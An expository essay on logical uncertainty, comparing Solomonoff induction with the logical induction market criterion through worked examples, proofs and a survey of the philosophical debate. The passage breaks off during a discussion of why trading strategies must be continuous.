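# Universal inductors and logical induction: what they are and how they differ from Solomonoff induction

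## Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about mathematics

Solomonoff induction, logical induction and universal inductors are mathematical models of how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities and improve them over time. Ray Solomonoff published his method in 1964. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far, and it assumes unlimited computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A universal inductor is a version of this construction that works on infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Comparing the three requires distinguishing uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about mathematics, since ordinary probability theory can describe only the first.

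### Two ways of not knowing an output

An observer can know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unsure of its output. The input may have come from a coin toss that the observer did not see, in which case thinking won't help and the observer has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer has not run it. In that case, the observer already has all the information that determines the answer and lacks only the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues, who use this example, call ignorance of the coin empirical uncertainty. They call ignorance of the digit logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

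A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of π in moments, but no known method could reach the 10^100th. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives each of the ten possible values of that digit a probability of about 1/10. He also gives a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. If the reasoner then finds that the last digit is odd, the probability doubles to about 1 in 115, and if the number is not divisible by 3 either, it rises to about 1 in 77. The reasoner makes these revisions by thinking a bit longer, without any new information from the outside world.

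People rely on such judgments all the time. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the British statistician I. J. Good pointed to chess players and applied mathematicians, who save time by assuming a theorem because it seems very likely. A common example is assuming that a term of a convergent sequence is close to the limit merely because the last three terms are close together. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. A weather forecaster, for example, has incomplete measurements of the air and too little time to solve the equations exactly.

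### Why a coherent reasoner knows every theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the usual axioms of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1. If A and B are incompatible, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B). Beliefs that satisfy these axioms are coherent.

A short consequence causes the trouble. Suppose A implies B. Then B can hold in two incompatible ways, either along with A or without it, so

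Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, and therefore Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). A statement is never more probable than anything it implies.

Now let A be "1+1=2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the digit is a 7, B is provable in arithmetic, and a provable statement follows from any statement, including A. So a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of A. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of B, and the reasoner must give B probability 0. Either way, a coherent reasoner can't give B the natural probability of 1/10.

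The tautology axiom, in its basic form, covers only the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), though some authors extend it to all logical truths. A reasoner who accepts only the basic form can remain uncertain about the digit, but not if the reasoner also gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic. A proof moves from A and "if A then B" to B. B can be false only if A is false, or if A is true and B is not. When both premises have probability 1, each of those cases has probability 0, so B must have probability 1 too. The same reasoning applies to every later line, so the theorem gets probability 1 however long the proof is.

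Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the resulting assumption that the reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. The assumption does little harm with coins and dice, where the consequences are easy to work out. For example, a coin that did not land heads must have landed tails. The assumption becomes absurd when a consequence would take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

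### The Dutch book argument

There is a well-known argument against the obvious remedy of dropping an axiom. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the early twentieth century by treating degrees of belief as prices. In the philosopher Alan Hajek's example, an agent with a credence of ½ in heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents and will buy or sell the bet at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets, bought or sold at the agent's own prices, that guarantees the agent a net loss.

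The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch book arguments gives the example of an agent who believes a sentence S to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. A bookie sells the agent a bet on each for $1.02 in total, and each bet pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one bet wins, so the agent loses two cents whatever happens. In general, prices that violate the probability axioms expose an agent to some set of bets that guarantees a loss, while coherent prices do not.

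A reasoner who hasn't computed the digit of π might price a $1 bet that it is a 7 at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a bookie who has computed it buys the bet for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is not, the bookie sells the bet and keeps the 10 cents. Either way the reasoner is certain to lose, because the digit could not have been otherwise, even though almost anyone would call the price sensible. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner would therefore have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every possible Dutch book.

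### What earlier writers asked for

Good saw the difficulty in 1950. His example was the statement that the millionth figure of π is a 7. Nobody had calculated that figure, so a probability of about 1/10 was natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", but he admitted that his own theory forbade it. To repair this, he changed one axiom so that equivalent statements had to receive equal probabilities only "if you have seen that E and F are equivalent". A person who discovers a contradiction in a set of beliefs can then call them unreasonable *now*, without having to say that they were unreasonable all along.

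In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman formalised coherence for sentences of logic. His work lets us require that the beliefs a reasoner would reach with infinite time to think be coherent, even if its current beliefs are not. He also asked for a kind of generalisation, in which belief in "for every x, ψ(x)" approaches certainty as the reasoner checks more and more instances and, in the end, all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can meet both requirements, and their own gives up the one on generalisation.

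In a 1967 paper, the statistician L. J. Savage wanted probabilities for claims about remote digits to match how often similar claims are true, and a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking. In another paper that year, Ian Hacking proposed requiring Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has established that A implies B, and weakening the Dutch book test to match.

Hacking's idea is attractive, and people keep returning to it. When the computer scientist Aaronson (2016) drew attention to the logical induction paper in *Stuff That’s Happened*, the physicist Matt Leifer replied in the comments that logical omniscience was a pseudo-problem. He argued that rationality rules out only those bets that the agent *believes* are sure to lose. On this view, mathematicians could rationally bet on a conjecture before anyone had proved or refuted it. Leifer accepted that the addition rule would then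 hold only where the agent believes two statements to be incompatible. For example, someone may believe that "the next car is red" and "the next car is green" are exclusive, and then see a red car with green racing stripes.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered with an objection he traced to Eells. A test of this sort penalises only conflicts with facts the reasoner already knows, so it gives no incentive to discover new ones. This seems right. Leifer's rule permits a probability of 1/10 that a distant digit of π is a 9, but it also permits 99 percent for no reason. It is easy to allow uncertainty about mathematics, but Good and Hacking did not settle which probabilities a reasoner should hold before a proof is found.

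The problem also appears in the philosophy of science, as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and when Einstein derived the shift from general relativity in 1915, physicists counted it as strong support. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesian theory cannot account for this. If the evidence E is already certain, then Pr(E) = 1, and conditioning on it does not change the probability of a hypothesis H, so Pr(H given E) = Pr(H). Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposes that the support came from learning that relativity implies the shift. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this from the start, so Garber needed a Bayesian theory whose agents can discover implications. Colin Howson later argued that no approach in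 Garber's style can work, and that classical Bayesianism already has a straightforward solution. Even if he is right about Mercury, the problem of how to be uncertain about a digit of π remains.

### Bits, programs and proofs

A bit is a 0 or a 1. The string 01101 is a finite bit string, and an infinite bit sequence simply never ends. To give a probability distribution over infinite sequences, it is enough to give each finite string σ a number P(σ), the probability that the sequence begins with σ. The empty string gets 1, and each string's probability divides between its two one-bit extensions:

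P(σ) = P(σ0) + P(σ1).

For tosses of a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 2^(−n). Given σ, the next bit is a 1 with probability P(σ1)/P(σ). Suppose a distribution gives probability ½ to the sequence 0000… and ½ to 0101…. After a single 0, the next bit is a 1 with probability ½. After 01, only 0101… remains possible, so every later prediction is certain.

A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right answer. For example, the function that takes n to the nth digit of π is computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the function that outputs whether a given program halts or runs forever is not computable.

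Some computable functions take too long to compute in practice. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs stays below some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is more than 10^30. In work on logical induction, n is usually the number of a day, and a sequence is efficiently computable if its nth item can be computed in time polynomial in n. The nth digit of π meets this standard, but no known method computes the 2^n-th digit in polynomial time, so difficult examples use positions that grow at least as fast as 2^n.

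A theory is a set of axioms in a formal language. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, is the usual example. A sentence is provable if a finite chain of logical steps leads from the axioms to it, and refutable if such a chain leads to its negation. If neither chain exists, the sentence is independent of the theory. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent theory with computably listable axioms and enough arithmetic has independent sentences. A simpler example is a sentence consisting of one new symbol that the axioms never mention, which they can neither prove nor refute.

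A program can list every theorem of such a theory by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but no program can determine whether an arbitrary sentence will ever appear on the list. More computing time is therefore not enough to achieve logical omniscience. In the same exchange with Leifer, Benson-Tilsen noted that beliefs which give the axioms probability 1 and respect "and", "or" and "not" are uncomputable. Provable sentences would all get probability 1 and refutable ones 0, so a program that computed the probabilities could tell the two groups apart, which no program can do for a theory with enough arithmetic.

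### Two prediction tasks

In sequence prediction, a reasoner sees the first n bits of a sequence, states the probability that the next bit is a 1, then sees that bit and repeats the process. The reasoner is uncertain about the world, and data reduce that uncertainty. Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, is the classic ideal for this task.

The other task is to judge a mathematical statement before it has been proved or refuted. Each day a theorem prover adds a few more sentences to the list of those it has proved. Well before the prover reaches a sentence, the reasoner should give it a high probability if the prover will eventually prove it and a low one if the prover will refute it. Logical induction approaches this with a weakened Dutch book test that considers only bookies who work in polynomial time.

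One can recast the mathematical task as sequence prediction by listing decidable sentences and writing 1 for each provable one and 0 for each refutable one. But this version assumes that the answers come in order, one per step, while a theorem prover may settle the thousandth sentence long before the third.

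## Solomonoff induction: predicting with a weighted mixture of all programs

Solomonoff's mixture gives more weight to shorter programs. It builds on the simpler Bayesian mixture, which has most of the same useful properties and needs only a list of hypotheses.

### Mixing a list of hypotheses

A measure is a probability distribution over infinite bit sequences. Take a list of measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, each a hypothesis about where the bits come from. Give each one a positive weight w(i), so that the weights add up to 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines the Bayesian mixture as the weighted average

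ξ(σ) = w(1)·μ₁(σ) + w(2)·μ₂(σ) + w(3)·μ₃(σ) + …

Given the bits σ seen so far, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is ξ(σ1)/ξ(σ). We get the same number if we update the weights after each bit. We multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and use them to average the hypotheses' predictions for the next bit.

Suppose the list has three hypotheses: "all ones" with weight ¼, "alternating, starting with 1" with weight ¼, and a fair coin with weight ½. If the sequence is all 1s, the mixture behaves as follows.

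| Bits seen | ξ of those bits | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Loss when it is, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 3/8 | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 111 | 5/16 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 1111 | 9/32 | 17/18 | 0.08 |

The probability dips to ½ after a single 1 because the alternating hypothesis requires a 0 next. A second 1 rules it out. After 1111, "all ones" has 8/9 of the weight and the coin has 1/9, so the next bit is a 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18.

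The last column uses logarithmic loss, the standard penalty in this field. If a predictor gave probability q to the bit that occurred, its loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for ½, and two bits for ¼. The probabilities given to the successive bits of σ multiply to ξ(σ), so the total loss on σ is −log₂ ξ(σ).

A short proof now shows how well the mixture does. No term in the sum for ξ(σ) is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

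ξ(σ) ≥ w(i)·μᵢ(σ).

This is the domination inequality. The mixture's regret against hypothesis i is its total loss minus the total loss of someone who predicted with μᵢ from the start. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

regret = −log₂ ξ(σ) + log₂ μᵢ(σ) ≤ −log₂ w(i).

The bound is a constant that holds for strings of every length and from any source. In the example, "all ones" has weight ¼ and predicts a run of 1s without any loss, so the mixture loses at most 2 bits in total on a run of any length. If the sequence begins 110 instead, this rules out both patterned hypotheses, and the mixture loses exactly one bit more than the fair coin.

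If hypothesis i correctly predicts every bit of a sequence with certainty, the mixture's total loss on that sequence is at most −log₂ w(i) bits. Its loss on individual bits must then shrink to zero, so its probability for the correct bit approaches 1. It can assign the correct bit a probability of ½ or less at most −log₂ w(i) times, since each such prediction adds at least one bit of loss. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives a similar result for random sources. If one of the listed measures generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

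### Putnam's diagonal argument

The toy mixture does badly on 110110110… because no hypothesis on its list describes that pattern, so it predicts ½ forever after the third bit. A longer list would help, and in principle the list can include every computable measure, because there are only countably many programs. A measure μ is computable if a program can calculate μ(σ) to any desired accuracy. The mixture of all computable measures converges on every computable sequence, meaning every sequence whose nth bit some program can output when given n. Solomonoff described this mixture in 1964 and noted that it is not computable.

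The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a general reason for this in 1963. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam asked that such a method be computable and that it eventually pick up every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can do both.

Every computable predictor p does badly on some computable sequence. Suppose for simplicity that p's probabilities are exact fractions. We can build the sequence one bit at a time by running p on the bits so far. If p gives a 1 a probability of at least ½, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the correct bit a probability above ½, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that ran this program would have zero loss.

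The sequence that defeats p can be very simple. The toy mixture assigns probability ¾ to a first bit of 1, so its sequence starts with 0, which eliminates both patterned hypotheses. The fair coin then assigns probability ½ to each bit, so the rule for ties adds a 0 at every step. The toy mixture can therefore never learn the sequence 0000….

Putnam thought that one method satisfied both conditions. It accepts the first hypothesis proposed so far that fits the data, and keeps it until the data refute it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, follows Kevin Kelly and co-authors in denying that this method is an exception. The method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can generate a supply that includes every computable hypothesis, and Putnam's own construction applies to the method whenever a program does generate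 its supply. A Bayesian mixture with an equally broad outside supply would do just as well.

### Programs that read coin tosses

Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave Solomonoff's ideas a rigorous form around 1970. Sterkenburg explains Levin's approach by comparison with ordinary functions. No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every number. If one listed them as f₁, f₂, f₃, …, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. If the nth program gives no answer for n, then g gives none either, and the contradiction disappears. Levin extended the class of measures in the same way, by admitting hypotheses that may stop producing bits.

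This construction uses monotone machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a monotone machine as one that reads its input in one direction, writes output it can't erase, and waits for more input if it runs out. When the input to such a machine V is a sequence of fair coin tosses, P_V(σ) is the probability that its output begins with σ. The tosses begin with a given string p of length |p| with probability 2^(−|p|), so P_V(σ) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all p that make V's output begin with σ, excluding any p with a shorter initial part that already does so. A machine that copies its input generates the fair-coin measure, and one that ignores its input and prints 0s forever gives probability 1 to the sequence 0000….

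Some machines lose probability along the way. Imagine one that reads a single toss. On heads it prints 1s forever, and on tails it prints one 0 and then nothing more. The string 0 has probability ½, while 00 and 01 both have probability 0. In general, monotone machines guarantee only that

P_V(σ) ≥ P_V(σ0) + P_V(σ1).

A function that satisfies this inequality and assigns the empty string a value of at most 1 is a semimeasure. The semimeasures that come from monotone machines are also lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce rising estimates that converge to P_V(σ), though not a bound on their error. Levin showed that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine.

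A universal monotone machine U can imitate any other. Its input starts with a code word for some machine V, and U then treats the rest of the input as V would. With U in place of V, the sum becomes the universal semimeasure

M(σ) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the minimal inputs p that make U print σ.

If V's code word is c bits long, the coin tosses produce it with probability 2^(−c), so M(σ) ≥ 2^(−c)·P_V(σ) for every σ. This means that M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, since U is a monotone machine. By Putnam's argument, no computable measure dominates all computable measures.

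A second definition of M looks more like the mixtures above. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, lists all the lower semicomputable semimeasures and gives the ith one weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number i. A theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, which Sterkenburg later extended, shows that mixtures of this kind and universal machines yield the same class of semimeasures.

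Solomonoff induction predicts a 1 after σ with probability M(σ1)/M(σ). The regret bound also applies here, and Young states it in terms of program length. M's regret against the predictor from V is at most the length of V's code word. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, the total loss of Solomonoff induction on those digits never exceeds 1,000 bits. If the source is random but computable, even someone who knows it will make some expected number E of wrong guesses. Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E, according to a result cited in Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

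### Why the predictions are only limit-computable

We can approximate M(σ) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing σ. The estimate never decreases, but no similar procedure gives upper bounds that converge to M(σ), because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print σ later.

A prediction requires the ratio M(σ1)/M(σ). Dividing the current estimate of M(σ1) by the current estimate of M(σ) gives an estimate of this ratio, which converges to the right value because M(σ) is above 0. The estimate rises when another program that prints σ1 is discovered, and falls when one that prints σ0 is discovered, because that increases only the denominator. The predictions are therefore limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value, but a later estimate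 may be worse than an earlier one.

Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate Solomonoff induction's predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof by contradiction.

1. Consider strings of 1s. The all-ones sequence is computable, so M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the string grows. A search through longer strings and better approximations must eventually find one where the lower estimate exceeds ½. Stop there and add a 0.
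2. Add 1s again. The string so far, followed by 1s forever, is another computable sequence, so the search must succeed again. When it does, add another 0.
3. Repeat this without end. Each search finishes, so the resulting sequence is computable.

Just before each of these 0s, M assigned a probability above ½ to a 1, and so less than ½ to the 0 that followed. This happens infinitely often. But M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, which allows only finitely many such mistakes, so the supposed program can't exist.

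Approximability is of limited use in practice because a forecaster has to stop calculating and announce a number. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, and some computable sequence will defeat it. Admitting all limit-computable predictors as competitors doesn't help either, because Putnam's construction works again at that level for anyone with an oracle for the halting problem. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists. He adds that those willing to give up computability could use the plain mixture of computable measures, which loses no probability and rests on a more natural assumption. M still has the advantage that a program can list all of M's hypotheses, which is impossible for the computable measures.

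### The choice of universal machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each gives its own version of M. Defenders usually begin their reply with Kolmogorov complexity, the length K_U(σ) of the shortest program that makes U print σ. If U can imitate V with a code word of length c, then any program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, so

K_U(σ) ≤ K_V(σ) + c for every σ.

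The same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can determine the result for a string of twenty bits. The constant can also be arbitrarily large.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) asks what to predict after ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s forever". On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so Solomonoff induction could expect a 1. The name refers to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every green emerald observed so far is also grue, and whether "green" is the simpler word depends on the language.

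Predictions based on different universal machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, which is the usual reason given for not worrying about the choice of machine. This follows from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which applies because any two versions of M, once normalised, dominate each other. However, Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, proves that for every universal machine there is another, and a sequence on which their predictions never converge. Such a sequence must be uncomputable, because both versions converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence. The choice of machine is a more serious problem in the short run, since the theory gives no reason to prefer 0 after ten 0s and no way to tell how many 0s a poorly chosen machine will need before it favours 0.

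### Whether simplicity does any work

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. They see his prior as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with Occam's preference for the simplest. The mixture includes every program, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

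Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the method's success. The proof of convergence uses only domination, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. Other random inputs, such as a biased coin, also generate the same class of predictors as the fair coin. Convergence is still guaranteed with these inputs, even though a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone and so is no longer a direct measure of simplicity.

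He seems right about convergence, but the weights affect how fast a mixture learns, since the regret bound is −log₂ w(i). Infinitely many weights that add up to at most 1 must eventually become small, so some hypotheses have to come late in the order. The mathematics doesn't determine which ones, and choosing an order that suits the world takes the kind of judgement that a universal prior was supposed to replace.

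### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff accepted that nobody could compute his predictor and proposed it as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approach. A simple approximation stops the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that defending the predictor as a standard to approximate conflicts with the claim that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run.

Any approximation that people can use is a computable measure, he argues, and by Putnam's argument it gives probability 0 to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability 0 to different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies, so defenders can't have both computability and guaranteed convergence. For instance, the fair-coin measure gives probability 0 to 0000…, while another computable measure might give that sequence probability ½. If the data are all 0s, the probability that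 the 0s will continue forever approaches 1 under the second measure and stays at 0 under the first. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that when one measure gives positive probability to an event that has probability 0 under another, it must also give positive probability to this kind of growing disagreement.

To avoid this problem, a referee suggested that someone might hold the true Solomonoff prior and use an approximation only to report it, as people use decimals to report π. Neth replies that a physical reasoner can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it's unclear what holding the true one would mean. One could also require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events, but they would then share assumptions beyond computability, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

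The argument shows only that two sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, not that they will disagree on real data. Sterkenburg's objection to treating Solomonoff induction as a gold standard is stronger. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore excludes no computable predictor unless it also specifies the machine.

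### What the lost probability means

M is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. A reasoner who uses them as betting prices is therefore open to a Dutch book. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example in which the empty string has probability 1 and every string of length n ≥ 1 has probability 2^(−n−1). A first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 each have probability ¼, which leaves half the probability unassigned. If a bit is sure to arrive, a bookie could buy a bet that pays $1 on each outcome, spend 50 cents in total, and collect $1 either way.

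Wyeth and Hutter discuss two interpretations of the missing half. Earlier work treated it as the probability that the sequence ends, which some authors call "death" because they imagine an agent whose observations stop. On that view the bookie has no sure profit, since both bets lose if the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to treat the missing half as complete ignorance. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing half differently, so the probability that the first bit is a 1 can be anything from ¼ to ¾. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of ending. Sterkenburg also objects to the first interpretation, because the bits themselves could encode the end of a sequence.

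Solomonoff addressed this by normalising M, which keeps the ratio between M(σ0) and M(σ1) but rescales them at each step so that they add up to the normalised value for σ. In the example, each first bit then gets probability ½. According to Leike and Hutter, the normalised version still dominates everything that M dominates and predicts just as well, but it is only limit-computable. Discarding the programs that stop printing would be more direct, but no algorithm can identify them all. For some universal machines, the function left after removing them is not even limit-computable.

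### What the method assumes

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable measure generates the data. Consider the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. No program prints it, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover sequences in which only some bits follow a computable rule, the subject of *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026). Nobody knows whether nature produces only computable patterns. The regret bound does not depend on the answer, since it holds on every sequence. But it guarantees only that M will do nearly as well as any computable predictor, and on some sequences all computable predictors do badly.

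Solomonoff induction also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the output of every program is already known. Suppose the nth bit of a sequence is 1 if the 10^n-th digit of π is odd. A short program prints this sequence, given unlimited time, so M's total loss is at most the length of that program and its predictions approach certainty. This holds even though no known method can calculate the hundredth bit in practice, because M is defined by what programs *eventually* print, however long they take. A reasoner who uses M can be unsure which program is producing the data, but never what a particular program will output. Stopping each program after a fixed time would remove this assumption, but also the convergence guarantee.

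## The logical induction criterion: a market that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction drops the assumption that a reasoner already knows what every program will output. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as betting prices, as the Dutch book argument does, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement the logical induction criterion and define it in terms of a stock market.

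### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

For every sentence φ of a formal language, there is an imaginary share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A pricing P is a computable function that gives each sentence a rational price P(φ) between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. If P₇(φ) = 0.4, the reasoner will buy or sell shares of φ at 40 cents on day 7, and we read the price as a probability of 40 percent. The definition doesn't require prices to obey the axioms of probability. A sentence and its negation could both be priced at 90 cents, though the reasoner would then lose money to anyone who sold it both shares.

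Listing prices day by day separates what a reasoner believes now from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but given a sum of twenty ones, they have to count, and the probability they assign to the sum being even may change when they finish.

The reasoner gets its information from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. For Peano arithmetic, D_n could be the set of all theorems with a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as a database to which mathematicians keep adding machine-checked proofs.

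Valuing a share before any proof arrives requires considering possible outcomes. Each is represented by a world, which assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is propositionally consistent if it respects "and", "or" and "not". For example, "φ and ψ" must be true exactly when φ and ψ are both true. A world is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in D_n true.

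A plausible world may make both "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" true, because neither sentence has the form of the other's negation. Such a world stays plausible until the deductive process lists something that rules it out. Although this standard is weak, a program can apply it to any finite set of sentences by trying every combination of true and false and discarding those that conflict with D_n. No program can determine in general which combinations are consistent with arithmetic. But if the deductive process eventually lists every theorem of a theory, the worlds that remain plausible forever are exactly the ones consistent with that theory.

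### Trading strategies

A trading strategy for day n has the form

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + ξ₂φ₂ + … + ξ_kφ_k.

Here ξ₁ is the number of shares of φ₁ to buy, with a negative number for a sale, and similarly for the other sentences. The cash term c records the money that changes hands:

c = −(ξ₁·P_n(φ₁) + ξ₂·P_n(φ₂) + … + ξ_k·P_n(φ_k)).

For example, buying 3 shares at 40 cents costs $1.20 and selling 2 shares at 30 cents brings in 60 cents, so c = −0.60. Every trade is worth zero at that day's prices, so profit depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

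Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader who knows basic arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Trade | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | −$3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | +$0.98 |

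The trader pays $2.47 in all. Until the deductive process lists "1+1=2", some plausible worlds make that sentence false, and in the worst of them the trader is down $6.47. Once it is listed, the four shares of "1+1=2" are worth $4, and the trader owes nothing on the three shares of its negation that it sold. The trader is then ahead by $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and by $0.53 if it is true.

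The number of shares can also depend on today's prices and those of earlier days. A strategy may combine prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1. For example, if φ is δ dollars cheaper than its double negation, "not not φ", a strategy can buy δ shares of φ and sell δ shares of "not not φ". At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it trades a tenth of a share each way and gains one cent, whether φ is true or false.

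A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program, given n, can output T_n in time polynomial in n. The program doesn't need the prices as input, because T_n is a formula in which they appear as variables. Unlike the hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture, each of which has to predict the whole sequence of observations, a trader can specialise in one kind of error, such as a mismatch between the prices of φ and its double negation, without estimating whether φ is true.

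### What counts as exploitation

On any day, a trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. Its plausible net worth is the range of these values over all the worlds that are plausible that day. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above, meaning that its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

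Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares. They are worth $9 in some plausible worlds and nothing in others, so its net worth is either +$4.50 or −$4.50, depending on the world. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by $5 on day 10 and by $50 on day 100. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

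If the trader instead bought a sentence that the deductive process never settles, its net worth after n days of buying at 50 cents could be anything from −n/2 to +n/2 dollars. The possible gains are again unlimited, but so are the possible losses, and the trader therefore does not exploit the market.

A trader can also exploit a market by buying only sentences that are never proved or disproved. Let φ and ψ be sentences such that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. At first it could lose the whole $5, since φ and ψ might both be false. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader has gained at least $5. If both are true, it has gained $15. No share ever pays out, but the gain still counts under the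 definition because the two prices conflict with a known theorem. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase and its gains grow without limit.

### Why strategies must be continuous

The market's prices on day n have to take account of the traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. This can leave the market with no workable price. An example is the sentence χ, "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents." Arithmetic can express such a sentence about any computable market. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers make at least 50 cents a share; otherwise, χ is false and sellers make at least 50 cents a share.

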